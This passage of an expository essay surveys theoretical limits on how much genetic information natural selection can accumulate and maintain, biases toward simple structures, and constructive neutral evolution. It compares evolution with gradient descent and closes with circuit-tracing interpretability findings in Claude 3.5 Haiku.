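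The best-known early limit on maintenance comes from Manfred Eigen, who asked in 1971 how long the genome of a primitive organism could be. If each of L sites has a probability μ of being miscopied, a copy has no errors with a probability of about e^(−μL). Suppose the best genome leaves twice as many offspring as any mutant. It can then persist only if more than half of its copies are perfect, which requires

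L < ln 2 / μ

With one copying error per hundred sites, selection can maintain a genome of at most about 70 sites. In a longer genome, errors build up faster than selection can remove them, which Eigen called an error catastrophe.

### The 25-megabyte argument

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, tried to combine the two kinds of limit into a ceiling for humans. He started from Worden's result and assumed that mammals have about one bit of selection per generation. He added the principle biologists call "one mutation, one death". A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 will spread to about 10,000 carriers before it kills anyone, so on average each harmful mutation causes one death, however mild it is. Protecting any functional base therefore takes the same amount of selection.

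Mammals miscopy about one base in 100 million per generation. A genome with 100 million functional bases would receive about one harmful mutation per generation. Yudkowsky took this to be the most that one bit of selection could remove. At two bits per base, the limit is 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky then wrote a program to check the argument, and the results did not match it. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of information a population could support scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate, whereas Yudkowsky's argument implied that it scaled with the inverse. At a mutation rate of one in 100 million, this raises the limit from on the order of 10⁸ bases to on the order of 10¹⁶.

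According to a summary on the LessWrong Wiki, the mistake is to overlook that one death can remove many mutations, even if every mutation must be removed by a death. Suppose individuals carry N harmful mutations on average and random mating keeps shuffling these mutations. The number then varies between individuals by about √N, so if the half with more mutations dies, the average falls by roughly √N. If all 3 billion human bases were functional, each child would receive about 30 new harmful mutations. The average would rise until selection removed 30 per generation, which happens when N is around one or two thousand, or less than one harmful mutation per million bases.

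This calculation assumes that selection ranks everyone perfectly by their number of mutations, which does not happen in any real environment. The derivation's failure does not show that the human genome contains more than 25 megabytes of useful information. Yudkowsky advised readers not to cite his calculation, but kept the older view that some limit exists.

### What recombination changes

The inverse square appears because sexual reproduction recombines genomes. The physicist David MacKay had already analysed this effect in *Why have sex?* (2002), which modelled N individuals with G bits each. Every bit is either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is its number of good bits. The population doubles in each generation, and the fitter half survives.

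If children differ from their parents only by mutation, a higher mutation rate makes them more varied. But once most bits are good, most mutations are harmful, so a higher rate also makes the average child less fit. The best balance between these effects yields up to roughly one bit per generation, in line with Worden's limit. Recombination adds variety without lowering average fitness. When each bit comes at random from one parent or the other, the children are as fit as their parents on average, but their fitness varies by about √G. Selecting the better half therefore raises the average by about √G each generation.

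For a genome of 1,000 bits that starts out random, MacKay's formulas predict that reaching perfection takes about 80 generations with recombination and about 2,000 without it. His simulation of 1,000 individuals closely followed the prediction for recombination. Even with recombination, the information gained per generation is limited, because specifying which of 2N children survive takes at most 2N bits. In populations much smaller than √G, bad bits also become permanent by chance.

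Worden's postscript mainly criticizes this model. He objects that MacKay never defines information in the phenotype, and that it is absurd to describe life by adding up the effects of separate bases. A protein's shape is not a sum of contributions from its amino acids. A chain of chemical reactions needs every enzyme to work, so fitness is at least a product of many factors, which is zero if any factor is zero.

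MacKay's argument against the old limit still works when fitness effects multiply, as long as no factor is zero. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and selection of the fitter half depends only on how individuals rank. Worden's case is stronger when parts are useless separately. MacKay tested a mild version of this by rewarding pairs of bits only when the two bits differed. Recombination was a disadvantage at first because it broke up good pairs, but the sexual population eventually became fitter because it removed harmful mutations better.

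Worden also gives the example of a new organ that takes 40 bits and evolves in ten stages of four bits. If each stage improves fitness by 2%, it takes about 130 generations to spread, so the whole organ takes about 1,300, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. Worden can think of no way for sex to make each stage spread faster, but recombination lets many variants spread at once. If the ten stages were useful independently, they could all spread in the same 130 generations, though the organ would still take 1,300 if each stage needed the previous one. How fast evolution can gain information therefore depends partly on how many improvements are available at the same time.

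### A general bound on the rate

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that does not assume additive fitness. They measure information by comparing evolution under selection with the same process without it. Let ψ(u) be the probability of an outcome u with selection and φ(u) its probability without. The information is

D(U) = Σ ψ(u) log₂(ψ(u)/φ(u))

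where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Take a site with two variants that are equally common without selection. If selection makes the better one certain, D is 1 bit, and if it only raises the probability to 75%, D is 0.19 bits. This definition can therefore count sites that selection influences only slightly.

Hledík and colleagues apply the measure at three levels. X is the mix of genotypes in a population, G is a genotype drawn from that population, and Z is a trait. They prove that

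D(X) ≥ D(G) ≥ D(Z)

The first inequality holds because selection can also change how varied a population is without changing which genotype is likely overall. The second holds because any information about the trait has to be in the genotype. A limit on D(X) therefore applies at all three levels. This also meets Worden's demand for a measure of information in the phenotype.

They measure the cost of selection by how unequally individuals reproduce. If x is a genotype's share of the population and w is its expected number of offspring divided by the average, then

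C = Σ x w log₂ w

summed over the genotypes. If half the population leaves twice the average number of offspring and the other half leaves none, C is 1 bit. If one half leaves 1% more than the average and the other half 1% less, C is only about 0.00007 bits. An organism can have only so many offspring, so C has a maximum in any real species.

In each generation, the expected gain in D(X) is at most

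k N C

where N is the population size and C is the average cost. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents. N appears because producing the next generation takes N births, and selection biases the choice of a parent at each birth by C bits.

The early limits lacked the factor N because Kimura and Worden used models that left out chance, which makes a large difference when selection is weak. Without selection, a new mutation in one member of a population of 100 has a 1% chance of eventually spreading to everyone. The most extreme way to guarantee that it spreads is to let only its carrier reproduce. This adds log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, but the cost of selection is also 6.6 bits, so selection gains only one bit per unit of cost.

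Now suppose the mutation gives an advantage of only 0.1%. Its chance of spreading rises from 1% to about 1.1%, which amounts to 0.00007 bits of information. The total cost is only about 0.0000007 bits, so selection gains about 100 bits, or N bits, per unit of cost. Random fluctuations almost entirely determine whether the mutation spreads or disappears, and selection only slightly changes the odds. Under strong selection, most of the cost comes from making the mutation spread faster, which adds nothing to the final result.

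One weakly selected site contributes almost nothing, but a trait such as height depends on very many of them. Hledík and colleagues calculate that a population of 10,000 with a cost of 0.03 bits per generation could gain at most 600 bits per generation. At that rate, it would gain 600 million bits in a million generations, which is 10% of the human genome's raw capacity. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection is strong and has a high cost, and changing conditions can undo earlier adaptation.

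### Keeping what selection has gained

To study how selection maintains information, Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites each, free recombination and one copying error per 2,000 sites. Each site had two possible variants, and each copy of the better variant multiplied fitness by 1.01. The population started with random genomes and evolved until the average number of better variants stopped rising.

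Once the population had settled, it maintained 88 bits of information about the trait. Each of the 1,000 sites held only about 0.088 bits, so the better variant was present about 67% of the time instead of the 50% expected by chance. But across all the sites, this raises the typical number of good variants from 500 to about 670, almost 11 standard deviations above the chance average.

The cost of selection was 0.0012 bits per generation. Such a population takes on the order of 1/μ generations to adapt, here 2,000, so the total cost of reaching that state is a few bits. The early rule that information cannot exceed the cost of selection would have allowed only those few bits, but the new bound allows up to 80 times as many.

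For a single site, the information maintained per unit of cost depends on the strength of selection:

- strong selection: about ln 2 / μ
- weak selection: up to N / (μ(1 + 4Nμ))

With the simulation's settings, these formulas give about 1,400 and 74,000 bits. The simulation reached 71,000. The first formula is essentially Eigen's limit, because strong selection has to remove every mutation as soon as it appears. Weak selection tolerates many mutations, and for much of the time all 40 individuals have the same variant at a given site, so no selection takes place there.

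In another set of simulations with 10,000 sites, recombination made the sites evolve almost independently when selection was weak. When selection reached about 0.1 bits per generation, good variants often died out because they happened to share a genome with bad ones. Very strong selection maintained less information than moderate selection. Without recombination, the population maintained less information at any given strength of selection.

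*Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (Watkins, 2008) reached a similar conclusion from a thought experiment. Alice is in prison and can send messages only by selectively breeding flies. She releases the last generation, and Bob catches one fly and reads its genome. The most information she can send is a limit on what selection can maintain in each individual. With recombination and long genomes, this limit is about 0.115/μ² bits, where μ is the error rate. Without recombination, it is on the order of ln(N)/μ, however hard Alice selects. For an error rate of one in 1,000, the first formula gives 115,000 bits, while Eigen's formula for a genome that selection keeps free of errors gives about 700.

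To approach the higher figure, Alice needs a population of at least about 1/(4μ) and must spread her message thinly over very many sites. Watkins points out that some parts of a genome cannot work this way, because a cell dies if they contain errors. Eigen's limit still applies to those parts. The control of genes and growth might tolerate a more diffuse code, but he does not know whether evolution tends to produce one.

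Hledík and colleagues found no general limit on maintaining information like the one on accumulating it. Their formulas cover particular models, and they don't know whether some other form of selection could maintain more at the same cost. In typical populations, N/μ is much larger than the genome, so the genome's length may be the tighter limit. They cite a 2014 estimate by Rands and colleagues that selection constrains 8.2% of the human genome. That is about 250 million bases, two and a half times as many as Yudkowsky's argument allowed. However, most of these bases probably hold less than two bits each, because several sequences can do the same job.

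### Whether the environment sets a ceiling

In *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, Krakauer (2011) proposes a different kind of limit, that organisms cannot be more complex than the environment that selects them. He compares natural selection to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. Selection can only put into a genome the distinctions that the environment makes between organisms. On this view, learning has the same limit, with rewards playing the role that deaths play in selection.

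Krakauer measures complexity by mutual information, the number of bits of information a genome contains about the environment it evolved in. This can't exceed the variety of the possible environments. If there are four, for example, a genome can contain at most two bits about which one it evolved in. The principle is therefore true almost by definition, but it limits only this kind of information. If a species has had only one possible environment, its complexity by this measure is zero, whether it is a bacterium or a whale.

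In the simulation with 1,000 sites, the amount of information stored depends heavily on how it is measured. The environment followed a single unchanging rule, that more good variants are better, so the genomes could not contain information about variation in the environment. Yet selection maintained 88 bits by the measure that compares the result with chance. A simple rule can also require a complicated mechanism, as the rules of chess do in AlphaZero.

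Krakauer's limit on genome length rests on even narrower assumptions. He derives the usual 1/μ limit from a model in which all mutants are equally unfit and genomes do not recombine. He then combines it with a finding that mutation rates are inversely proportional to the fourth root of body mass, presumably because larger organisms can devote more energy to repair. A microbe with 16 times the mass would therefore have half the mutation rate and could maintain a genome twice as long. This prediction matches measurements of bacteria and similar organisms, but the studies of recombination show why it need not hold for animals.

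Even in Krakauer's account, the limit can rise, because organisms change their surroundings and are part of one another's environment. A bird that builds a nest creates new conditions, which may favour traits that lead to a different nest, and so on. Krakauer suggests that this feedback could produce unlimited complexity, though he calls the idea "a rather speculative and non-rigorous conjecture".

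### Improbable and intricate

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a more basic objection in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post. If most of a program's code appears at random or by copying, and someone can correct K bits along the way, those corrections account for only K bits, but far more than K bits of the finished program may do something useful. Yudkowsky agreed that a copied gene can quickly become a second useful gene, but replied that every functional base still has to survive copying errors. That is true, but the limit this sets is very loose when genomes recombine.

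Hledík's measure quantifies how improbable a result would be without selection, and an improbable result need not be complicated. If selection fixes the same base at 1,000 sites in a row, it adds 2,000 bits, though anyone could describe the sequence in a few words. Conversely, if one random sequence in a thousand produces a working protein, selection needs only about 10 bits to find and keep such a sequence, however intricate the protein's folding and its effects on the cell.

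The same applies to the body that grows from a genome, because selection has to supply only what the physics of growing tissue and a lifetime of experience would not have produced anyway. Features that arise without being selected for don't count toward the information selection has stored, so a limit on that information doesn't limit how complex those features can become.

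## What natural selection does to the complexity of its products

Natural selection can only act on variants that mutation has produced. If mutation produces simple forms far more often than complex ones, organisms will contain many simple forms even where simplicity has no advantage. But mutation also adds parts, and selection removes an extra part only if it reduces survival or reproduction.

### Simple forms arise more often

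*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) explains why evolution produces so many symmetrical structures by comparing mutation to a monkey typing at random. On a 50-key keyboard, the monkey has about one chance in 10¹⁶⁹⁹ of typing the 1,000 digits 010101…. If a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program, the chance of producing those digits rises to about one in 10³⁶, because a 21-character instruction to print "01" 500 times is enough. Mutations also make random changes, and the genome they change resembles a program more than a picture of the organism, since chemistry and growth have to turn it into a physical structure. A structure that needs few instructions leaves more of the genome free to vary, so more genomes produce it.

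Biologists call the rule that leads from genetic sequences to physical structures the genotype-phenotype map. For many such maps, Johnston and colleagues argue, the probability that a random genome produces a structure p obeys the same kind of bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues applied to networks with random weights,

P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b)

where a and b are again constants. The higher a structure's approximate Kolmogorov complexity K(p), the lower its maximum probability.

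The main test is a computer model of proteins that stick together into larger complexes. A genome of 384 bits describes up to 16 kinds of square tile, with a number on each side. Two sides can bond if their numbers form one of certain pairs. Assembly starts with one tile and adds others wherever a bond can form. A square of four tiles needs only one kind of tile, with numbers that bond with each other on two neighbouring sides, because each copy attaches to the last at a right angle and the fourth meets the first. An irregular shape needs several kinds of tile, and each side of every tile must form either the correct bond or none.

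Johnston and colleagues let populations of 100 genomes evolve, with the highest fitness for shapes of exactly 16 tiles. All 13,079,255 such shapes were equally fit. Five have every symmetry of a square, and another 12 look the same after a quarter turn. These 17 shapes made up about 30% of the outcomes, roughly 230,000 times their share if all shapes were equally likely. Selection explains why the shapes had 16 tiles, but not why so many were symmetric. The frequencies closely matched those in a sample of 100 million random genomes, which involved no selection.

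Real proteins show a similar pattern. Johnston and colleagues examined 34,287 protein complexes from a public database and measured the complexity of each by the number of different contact surfaces needed to assemble it. The most common arrangements needed few surfaces, and complexes of six proteins were far more symmetrical than the full set of possible arrangements. The relation between frequency and complexity was very close to the one found for the tiles, though they think this is partly luck because the model is so crude.

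RNA allows a more direct comparison, because software can predict which of a molecule's bases will pair up. Natural RNA molecules 30 bases long are predicted to fold into 17,603 of about three million possible pairing patterns. How often each pattern is predicted for natural molecules correlates at 0.71 with how often it is predicted for random sequences. For molecules of 100 bases, grouped by their overall shape, the correlation is 0.92. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) cites a more extreme case, in which all 68 overall shapes found in natural molecules 126 bases long are among the 96 that random sequences produce most often, out of about 10¹² possible shapes.

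### How much is left for selection

Selection is still the reason functional RNA molecules persist in the genome. Martin and colleagues point out that a random sequence would be unlikely to do any particular biological job, even if it folded into a common shape. Selection therefore determines which sequences survive, though the bias affects which shapes it has to work with.

The bias can outweigh a difference in fitness. Suppose that in a population of 1,000, one birth in 10,000 produces a simple variant with a 5% advantage, and one in 100 million produces a complex variant with a 20% advantage. The simple variant arises every ten generations on average, and about one in ten copies escapes early extinction, so a successful copy should arise after roughly 100 generations and spread through the population within a few hundred more. The complex variant arises once in 100,000 generations on average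 and escapes extinction about a third of the time, so a successful copy should take about 300,000 generations to arise. Martin and colleagues found this effect in simulations of biomorphs, branching figures that Richard Dawkins invented to illustrate the power of selection. Over a range of fitness values, the figure that arose more often took over first, although it was not the fittest.

But even if the complex variant arises later, it will eventually replace the simple one as long as mutation can still produce it and it keeps its advantage. The bias therefore limits what evolution produces in a given time more than what it can ever produce. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that the bias may also be weak for traits such as height, which depend on many genes and vary in all directions.

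It is less clear how far the argument extends beyond molecules. Ocklenburg and Mundorf objected in 2022 that asymmetry has functional advantages in nervous systems. In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022), Johnston and colleagues agreed, and added that complex and asymmetrical structures are abundant at every scale of biology. They made two predictions about the balance between bias and selection: early forms should be simpler than later ones, because rarer variants take longer to find, and random mutations should tend to simplify a structure. Studies of mammalian teeth and of leaves support both predictions, but nobody has established how the predictions apply to brains.

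A preference for simple components can also help complex organisms evolve. Many genomes produce the same simple component, so most mutations leave it intact. Johnston and colleagues suggest that such a component can more easily acquire an additional feature, such as a patch that binds to another protein, without losing its original function. Simple components might then combine into a complex whole.

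### A complex function with and without rewards along the way

Selection can build a complex function much faster when simpler functions also improve fitness. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested this with Avida, a software system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing time. Each program is a sequence of instructions drawn from a set of 26, only one of which performs a logical operation. That operation, NAND, gives 0 when both its inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise.

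Lenski and colleagues gave programs extra computing time for performing any of nine logical functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and marks the positions where they match. It needs at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program they could write for it had 19 instructions. The reward for each function doubled with every NAND operation it required, up to a 32-fold increase for EQU. The ancestor of every population could copy itself but perform none of the functions.

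| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and either six or seven of the others | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

No particular simpler function was necessary for EQU to evolve, but it never appeared in the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU. Those populations tried more genomes on average than the populations also rewarded for simpler functions, 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million. Fifty failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%, so the result does not show that EQU is unreachable without intermediate rewards. It does fit Valiant's argument that evolution can build complicated circuits in stages when each stage is useful.

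Lenski and colleagues traced one successful population from its ancestor and found that EQU first appeared after 111 steps in which an offspring differed from its parent. The program then had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed EQU. Twenty-two of those 35 also served simpler functions. The mutation just before EQU appeared had disabled another function and cut fitness by more than half, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected it, yet reversing it after EQU appeared destroyed EQU.

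The evolved mechanisms were usually longer than necessary. Across the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a median of 28 instructions when it first appeared, nine more than in the hand-written program. This count is probably too low, because blanking one instruction at a time misses parts that can substitute for each other. However, the comparison somewhat favors the hand-written program, because the evolved programs also had to copy themselves and often perform other functions. Avida also gave each program computing time in proportion to its length, which largely offset the extra time needed to copy a longer genome. The experiment shows that selection can build a complex mechanism through useful stages, but it provides little evidence about whether selection would shorten one when length is a disadvantage.

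### Parts that become necessary without being useful

An organism can also become more complex without any improvement in fitness. Suppose protein A works by itself, and protein B happens to stick to it without affecting its function. A mutation that would normally make A unstable may now do no harm, because B holds A in shape. The mutation can spread by genetic drift, the random change in how common a variant is. Once the whole population has the mutation, losing B would be harmful, so selection preserves B, and the organism needs two proteins for a job that A used to do alone.

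Arlin Stoltzfus described this process in 1999 and called it constructive neutral evolution. Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021), in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, explain that it is hard to reverse because more mutations create or deepen such a dependency than undo it. If a mutation at any of 50 sites in A would make it dependent on B, and each site mutates once in 100 million generations, then one of these neutral mutations becomes established after about two million generations. Undoing it requires a mutation back to the original base at that site, which takes about 300 million generations. By then, many of the other 49 sites will probably have changed too.

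A proton pump in fungi may be a real example. Part of the pump is a ring of ten protein units, which are of two kinds in most eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) but three in fungi. The third kind arose when a gene was copied. At first, either copy could do the work of the original. Each then lost a different part of the surface that binds to its neighbours, so each now fits only in certain positions and the ring needs both. Finnigan and colleagues reconstructed an ancestral version of the pump in 2012 and tested it in modern yeast. According to Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues, the extra kind of unit gave the pump no new function.

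The ancestors of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, first joined in pairs, perhaps without any benefit. When the pairs joined into groups of four, each unit began to affect how the others bound oxygen, which was immediately useful. We therefore cannot tell from a complicated structure alone whether selection favoured its complexity.

Nobody knows how much biological complexity arose through constructive neutral evolution. *An Assessment of Quaternary Structure Functionality in Homomer Protein Complexes* (2023) finds that joining identical proteins probably contributes nothing to biochemical function in a significant fraction of cases, although many of the surfaces where they meet show signs of selection. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues describe most proposed examples of the theory as speculative and point out that it still lacks a mathematical form. *The Constructive Neutral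 Evolution of Behaviour* (2025) extends the idea to whole animals but reports that the evidence there is limited.

### Costs too small for selection to remove

Extra parts are rarely free, since a cell has to copy more DNA and may have to make more protein. Whether selection can remove a slightly costly addition depends on the size of the population. If an addition reduces fitness by a fraction s in a population of N individuals with two copies of each gene, its chance of spreading to everyone, relative to a mutation with no effect, is approximately

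x / (eˣ − 1), where x = 4Ns

An addition that lowers fitness by one part in 100,000 is 0.81 times as likely as a neutral one to spread through a whole population of 10,000. In a population of a million, the ratio is about 10⁻¹⁶, so the addition would practically never spread that far.

Michael Lynch built a general account of genome evolution on this effect. In *The frailty of adaptive hypotheses for the origins of organismal complexity* (2007), he argues that biologists explain nearly everything as adaptation, although many features of genomes, genes and developmental pathways are hard to explain that way. In his account, genomes stay compact in large populations, while small populations accumulate slightly harmful DNA, some of which later mutates into something useful. Larger animals generally have smaller populations, and *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic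 Scaling in Animals* (2022) reports that effective population size, which measures how strongly drift acts, falls roughly in inverse proportion to the fifth root of body mass. A species whose members are a thousand times heavier would then have about a quarter of the effective population size.

LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, tested the idea in Avida. They started with programs of 15 instructions and let populations of 10 to 10,000 evolve for 250,000 generations. The smallest and largest populations ended with the longest genomes, with medians of 35 and 36 instructions. Small populations grew their genomes mainly through slightly harmful insertions, as Lynch's account predicts, whereas large ones grew theirs through rare beneficial insertions. The populations of ten evolved a median of four logical functions, compared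 with one in the largest and none at most sizes in between.

The small populations also had a high risk of extinction. Of the 100 populations of ten individuals, 47 died out after their genomes grew large and filled with harmful mutations, and the medians exclude them. Insertions and deletions were equally common in these experiments. When LaBar and Adami made deletions nine times as common as insertions, small populations lost their advantage, although the largest populations still gained new functions. Deletions outnumber insertions in many organisms, especially bacteria. Drift can therefore contribute to complexity in small populations, but a strong bias towards deletions can prevent this.

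### When selection amounts to gradient descent

A simplified form of natural selection follows the same path as gradient descent on average. Suppose a genome consists of two numbers, and fitness rises by 1 for each unit of the first and by 3 for each unit of the second. A parent has two offspring, one identical to it and one with a mutation that changes one of the numbers by 0.1 in either direction. Let the mutant win with a probability of one half plus a quarter of its fitness advantage. An increase in the first number then wins 52.5% of the time and a decrease 47.5%. For the second number, the figures are 57.5% and 42.5%. Averaged over the four equally likely mutations, the genome changes by

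(0.00125, 0.00375)

which has the same 1 to 3 ratio as the slopes. Each generation is therefore a very noisy uphill step.

The general proof needs much stronger conditions than biology provides. Each genome's fitness must never change, and a genome must consist of a fixed number of continuous quantities. Mutations must be infinitely small and equally likely in every direction. In the simplest version, one parent has two offspring, only one of them survives to reproduce, and genes don't mix. A second version allows larger populations and the mixing of genes, but the genes must mix so thoroughly that each mutation either spreads to the whole population or disappears.

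Real DNA has four bases instead of continuous values, many mutations have large effects, and an organism's fitness depends on the other organisms around it. Relaxing some of the conditions has little effect. If mutations are more common in some directions than others, for example, the average step still increases fitness, but no longer in the steepest direction. Fitness that changes as other organisms evolve matters more, because it makes selection more like training a system against copies of itself than like ordinary gradient descent.

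These conditions arguably remove most of what makes evolution distinctive, but the two processes still share more than local improvement with some randomness, because their average steps are uphill and proportional to the slope. Their noise can differ, however, and it can have a large effect on where either process ends up. The noise also grows with the size of the system. Estimating a slope in d dimensions from random mutations takes on the order of d trials. For a network with 7 billion weights, that means billions of trials to get the information that gradient descent gets from a single calculation of the slopes.

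### Neutral changes, extra parts and penalties

The equivalence is least helpful for the changes that make organisms more complex. The proof holds the number of quantities in the genome fixed, but gene duplication and the insertions in Avida increase it. The harmful mutation that led to EQU also cut fitness by more than half, which is far from the infinitely small step the proof assumes.

Evolution can also accumulate changes that don't affect fitness, whereas gradient descent moves all the weights together and only in directions that affect the loss. In the two-weight network, gradient descent never changes the difference between the weights, but mutation can. If each mutation adds 0.01 to one weight, chosen at random, and subtracts 0.01 from the other, the error stays the same, so selection does not interfere. After 10,000 such mutations, the difference between the weights will typically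 have changed by about 2. Random changes of this kind drive constructive neutral evolution. The contrast is less absolute in larger networks, where noise in SGD can cause some movement between equally good solutions.

A genome can grow as it evolves, but a network usually has a fixed number of weights during training. The network therefore can't gradually add new parts during a run. The mechanism it learns can still be large, because a large network starts with a lot of spare capacity that an evolving genome has to acquire. Engineers can also choose a bigger network for the next run, so the fixed size limits only a single run and doesn't come from gradient descent.

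Given enough time, weight decay removes any part of a network that no longer reduces the loss, however slight the penalty. Natural selection is less reliable in a small population, where a part that reduces fitness very slightly can spread almost as easily as one that doesn't reduce it. But weight decay penalises large weights, not the number of parts, and engineers choose its strength and can turn it off. Evidence that organisms keep useless parts is therefore weak evidence that a network trained with weight decay will keep them, and somewhat better evidence about one trained without it.

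Genomes and networks also differ in which complicated processes they can easily produce. A single mutation can alter a growth process that runs through an enormous number of chemical steps, without lengthening the genome. An ordinary network has a fixed number of layers, so a short program that takes many steps to run may not fit into one pass. CuriousApe11 also objected on LessWrong that the genome specifies how a brain learns, while gradient descent sets the weights that result from learning.

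The comparison is stronger where the two processes share a specific mechanism. Feldman's theorem places the same limit on evolution in Valiant's model and gradient descent on noisy averages, without requiring them to be alike in detail. The bias toward simple structures also applies to both, since it comes from the map between random settings and their results. Johnston and colleagues cite the experiments on random networks and SGD as support for their account of evolution. For questions about a particular network, though, measurements of that network are better evidence than any comparison with organisms.

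### Reading a network through its history

Even a loose comparison between natural selection and gradient descent can suggest useful methods. Naomi Saphra, who researches language models, argues that interpretability researchers should study how a model's structures developed during training, not only the finished model. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she adapts the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, replacing biology with AI and evolution with stochastic gradient descent.

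Saphra's main example is image classifiers in which some units respond strongly to only one kind of object, such as cats. When researchers prevented such units from forming during training, the network's performance improved, so finding them in a trained network doesn't show that the network needs them. Saphra compares them to vestigial features, which are left over from an earlier stage and no longer needed. This implies that a trained network can be more complex than its task requires, like the small addition models that had redundant steps.

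Switching a unit off after training can show that the network now depends on it, but not that a network needs such a unit to do the task, because other parts of the network may have come to rely on it. Biologists face the same problem with the third unit in the fungal proton pump. Researchers can save a network at many stages of training and repeat the process from different random starts, which gives them evidence that fossils rarely provide. In one type of language model, a particular internal structure appeared just before the model rapidly improved at difficult grammar, which supports a link between them. The evidence for a link is stronger if the structure and the behaviour also vary together across many training runs. Saphra notes that companies rarely release the intermediate stages of their large models, and that repeated runs of such models are rarer still.

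Saphra reports that starting a language model on a simple task can lock it into simple solutions and harm it when training is scaled up. In this case, a preference for simplicity early in training might leave a lasting limit, even without natural selection.

### Do extra parameters help organisms generalise?

*Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank, 2026) applies ideas from machine learning to biology. As a model gains adjustable parameters, its error on new data may fall, rise to a peak where the model can only just fit its training data, and then fall again. This pattern is called double descent, and it differs from what statisticians traditionally expected, which was that a model with too many parameters would memorise its data and do badly on new cases. For example, a curve with 20 adjustable coefficients can pass through 20 noisy measurements in only one way, and it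 may swing wildly between them. With 2,000 coefficients, infinitely many curves pass through the points, and a training method that favours small coefficients can find a smooth one.

Frank treats the connections that regulate an organism's genes as parameters, its evolutionary history as training data and new environments as the test. On this view, organisms with more complex regulation should cope better with unfamiliar conditions, so Frank predicts that yeast will generalise better than bacteria, and multicellular organisms better than single-celled ones. Older regulatory circuits should also work in a wider range of conditions than recently evolved ones, which may depend on chance features of a particular environment.

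Classical statistics adds a penalty for complexity to avoid the peak in the middle of the curve. Frank argues that biology tends not to penalise complexity as strongly, so evolving lineages are likely to pass through the whole curve. Lynch's account makes this more plausible for animals than for bacteria, because bacterial populations are large enough for selection to remove DNA that reduces fitness even slightly.

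The proposal is so far an argument by analogy, without new data. Spare parameters would also not be enough on their own, because something has to steer evolution towards the solutions that generalise, among all those that fit. The bias towards simple structures might do this, but Johnston and colleagues did not measure how well simple structures perform in new environments. Frank cites a 2008 study in which circuits that evolved under varying conditions generalised to new ones, so evolving under varied conditions may matter as much as having spare parameters.

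Researchers could test this in simulated organisms by giving populations the same history and the same fitness penalty for extra connections, varying only the number of connections available, and measuring how well the evolved circuits work in conditions the populations never encountered. Comparing bacteria, yeast and animals would be a poor test, because these groups differ in population size, lifespan and much else besides regulation.

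## What has been found inside large language models

Unlike a network that learns modular addition, a language model can almost always improve its predictions of the next word. Its weights also hold mechanisms for a huge number of tasks, so researchers can't work through all of them as Nanda and colleagues did with one small transformer. Instead, they usually trace how the model arrives at its next word for a single prompt.

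### How circuit tracing works

A model's computation is hard to trace through its own units, or neurons, because many of them respond to a mixture of unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to models having more concepts to represent than neurons, so each concept has to be spread over many neurons. They therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of the first using more readable units called features. The features replace the neurons in the model's processing layers but not its attention heads. The largest replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

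The replacement's training objective has two terms:

error in imitating the layers + λ × sum of tanh(c × strength)

The sum covers all the features, "strength" is the size of a feature's contribution, and λ and c are constants. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so any strongly active feature adds about λ to the objective. The second term is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features, and training favours replacements that use few features at a time.

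In a smaller research model with 18 layers, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts, which excluded very easy ones. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add correction terms, called error nodes, that supply whatever the features miss. They also fix the attention patterns at the original model's values. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, words and error nodes.

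These contributions form a graph that can have millions of links even for a short prompt. The researchers discard the parts with little influence on the output and group similar features by hand. The simplified graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because a different mechanism could have produced the same output. To test it, they strengthen or suppress features inside the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

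Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Another path led from the Dallas features to "Austin" without going through the Texas features. The researchers found several paths working in parallel on almost every prompt they investigated.

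### Adding 36 and 59

Addition is a good test of whether training finds simple mechanisms, because a very short method exists, which is to add the last digits, carry a 1 if necessary, and then add the tens. Haiku adds two-digit numbers differently. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the answer at roughly 92, while another looks up the last digits, 6 and 9, and finds that the answer ends in 5. Together they determine the answer without a separate step for carrying, because any estimate from 91 to 99 is closer to 95 than to any other number ending in 5.

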